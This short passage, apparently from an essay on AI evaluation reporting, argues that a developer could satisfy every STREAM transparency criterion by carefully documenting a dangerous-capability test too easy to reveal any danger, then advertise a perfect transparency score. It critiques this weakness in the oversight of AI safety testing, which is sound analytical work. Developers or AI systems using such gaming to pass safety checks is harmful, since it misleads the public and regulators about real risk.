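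The objection is much stronger when a firm can improve the new figure without changing anything readers care about. A nursing home has to bring in more staff at weekends, or at least move them from weekdays, to raise its reported weekend staffing. But a developer could meet every STREAM criterion by thoroughly describing a test that is too easy to reveal any danger, then advertise its perfect score for transparency.
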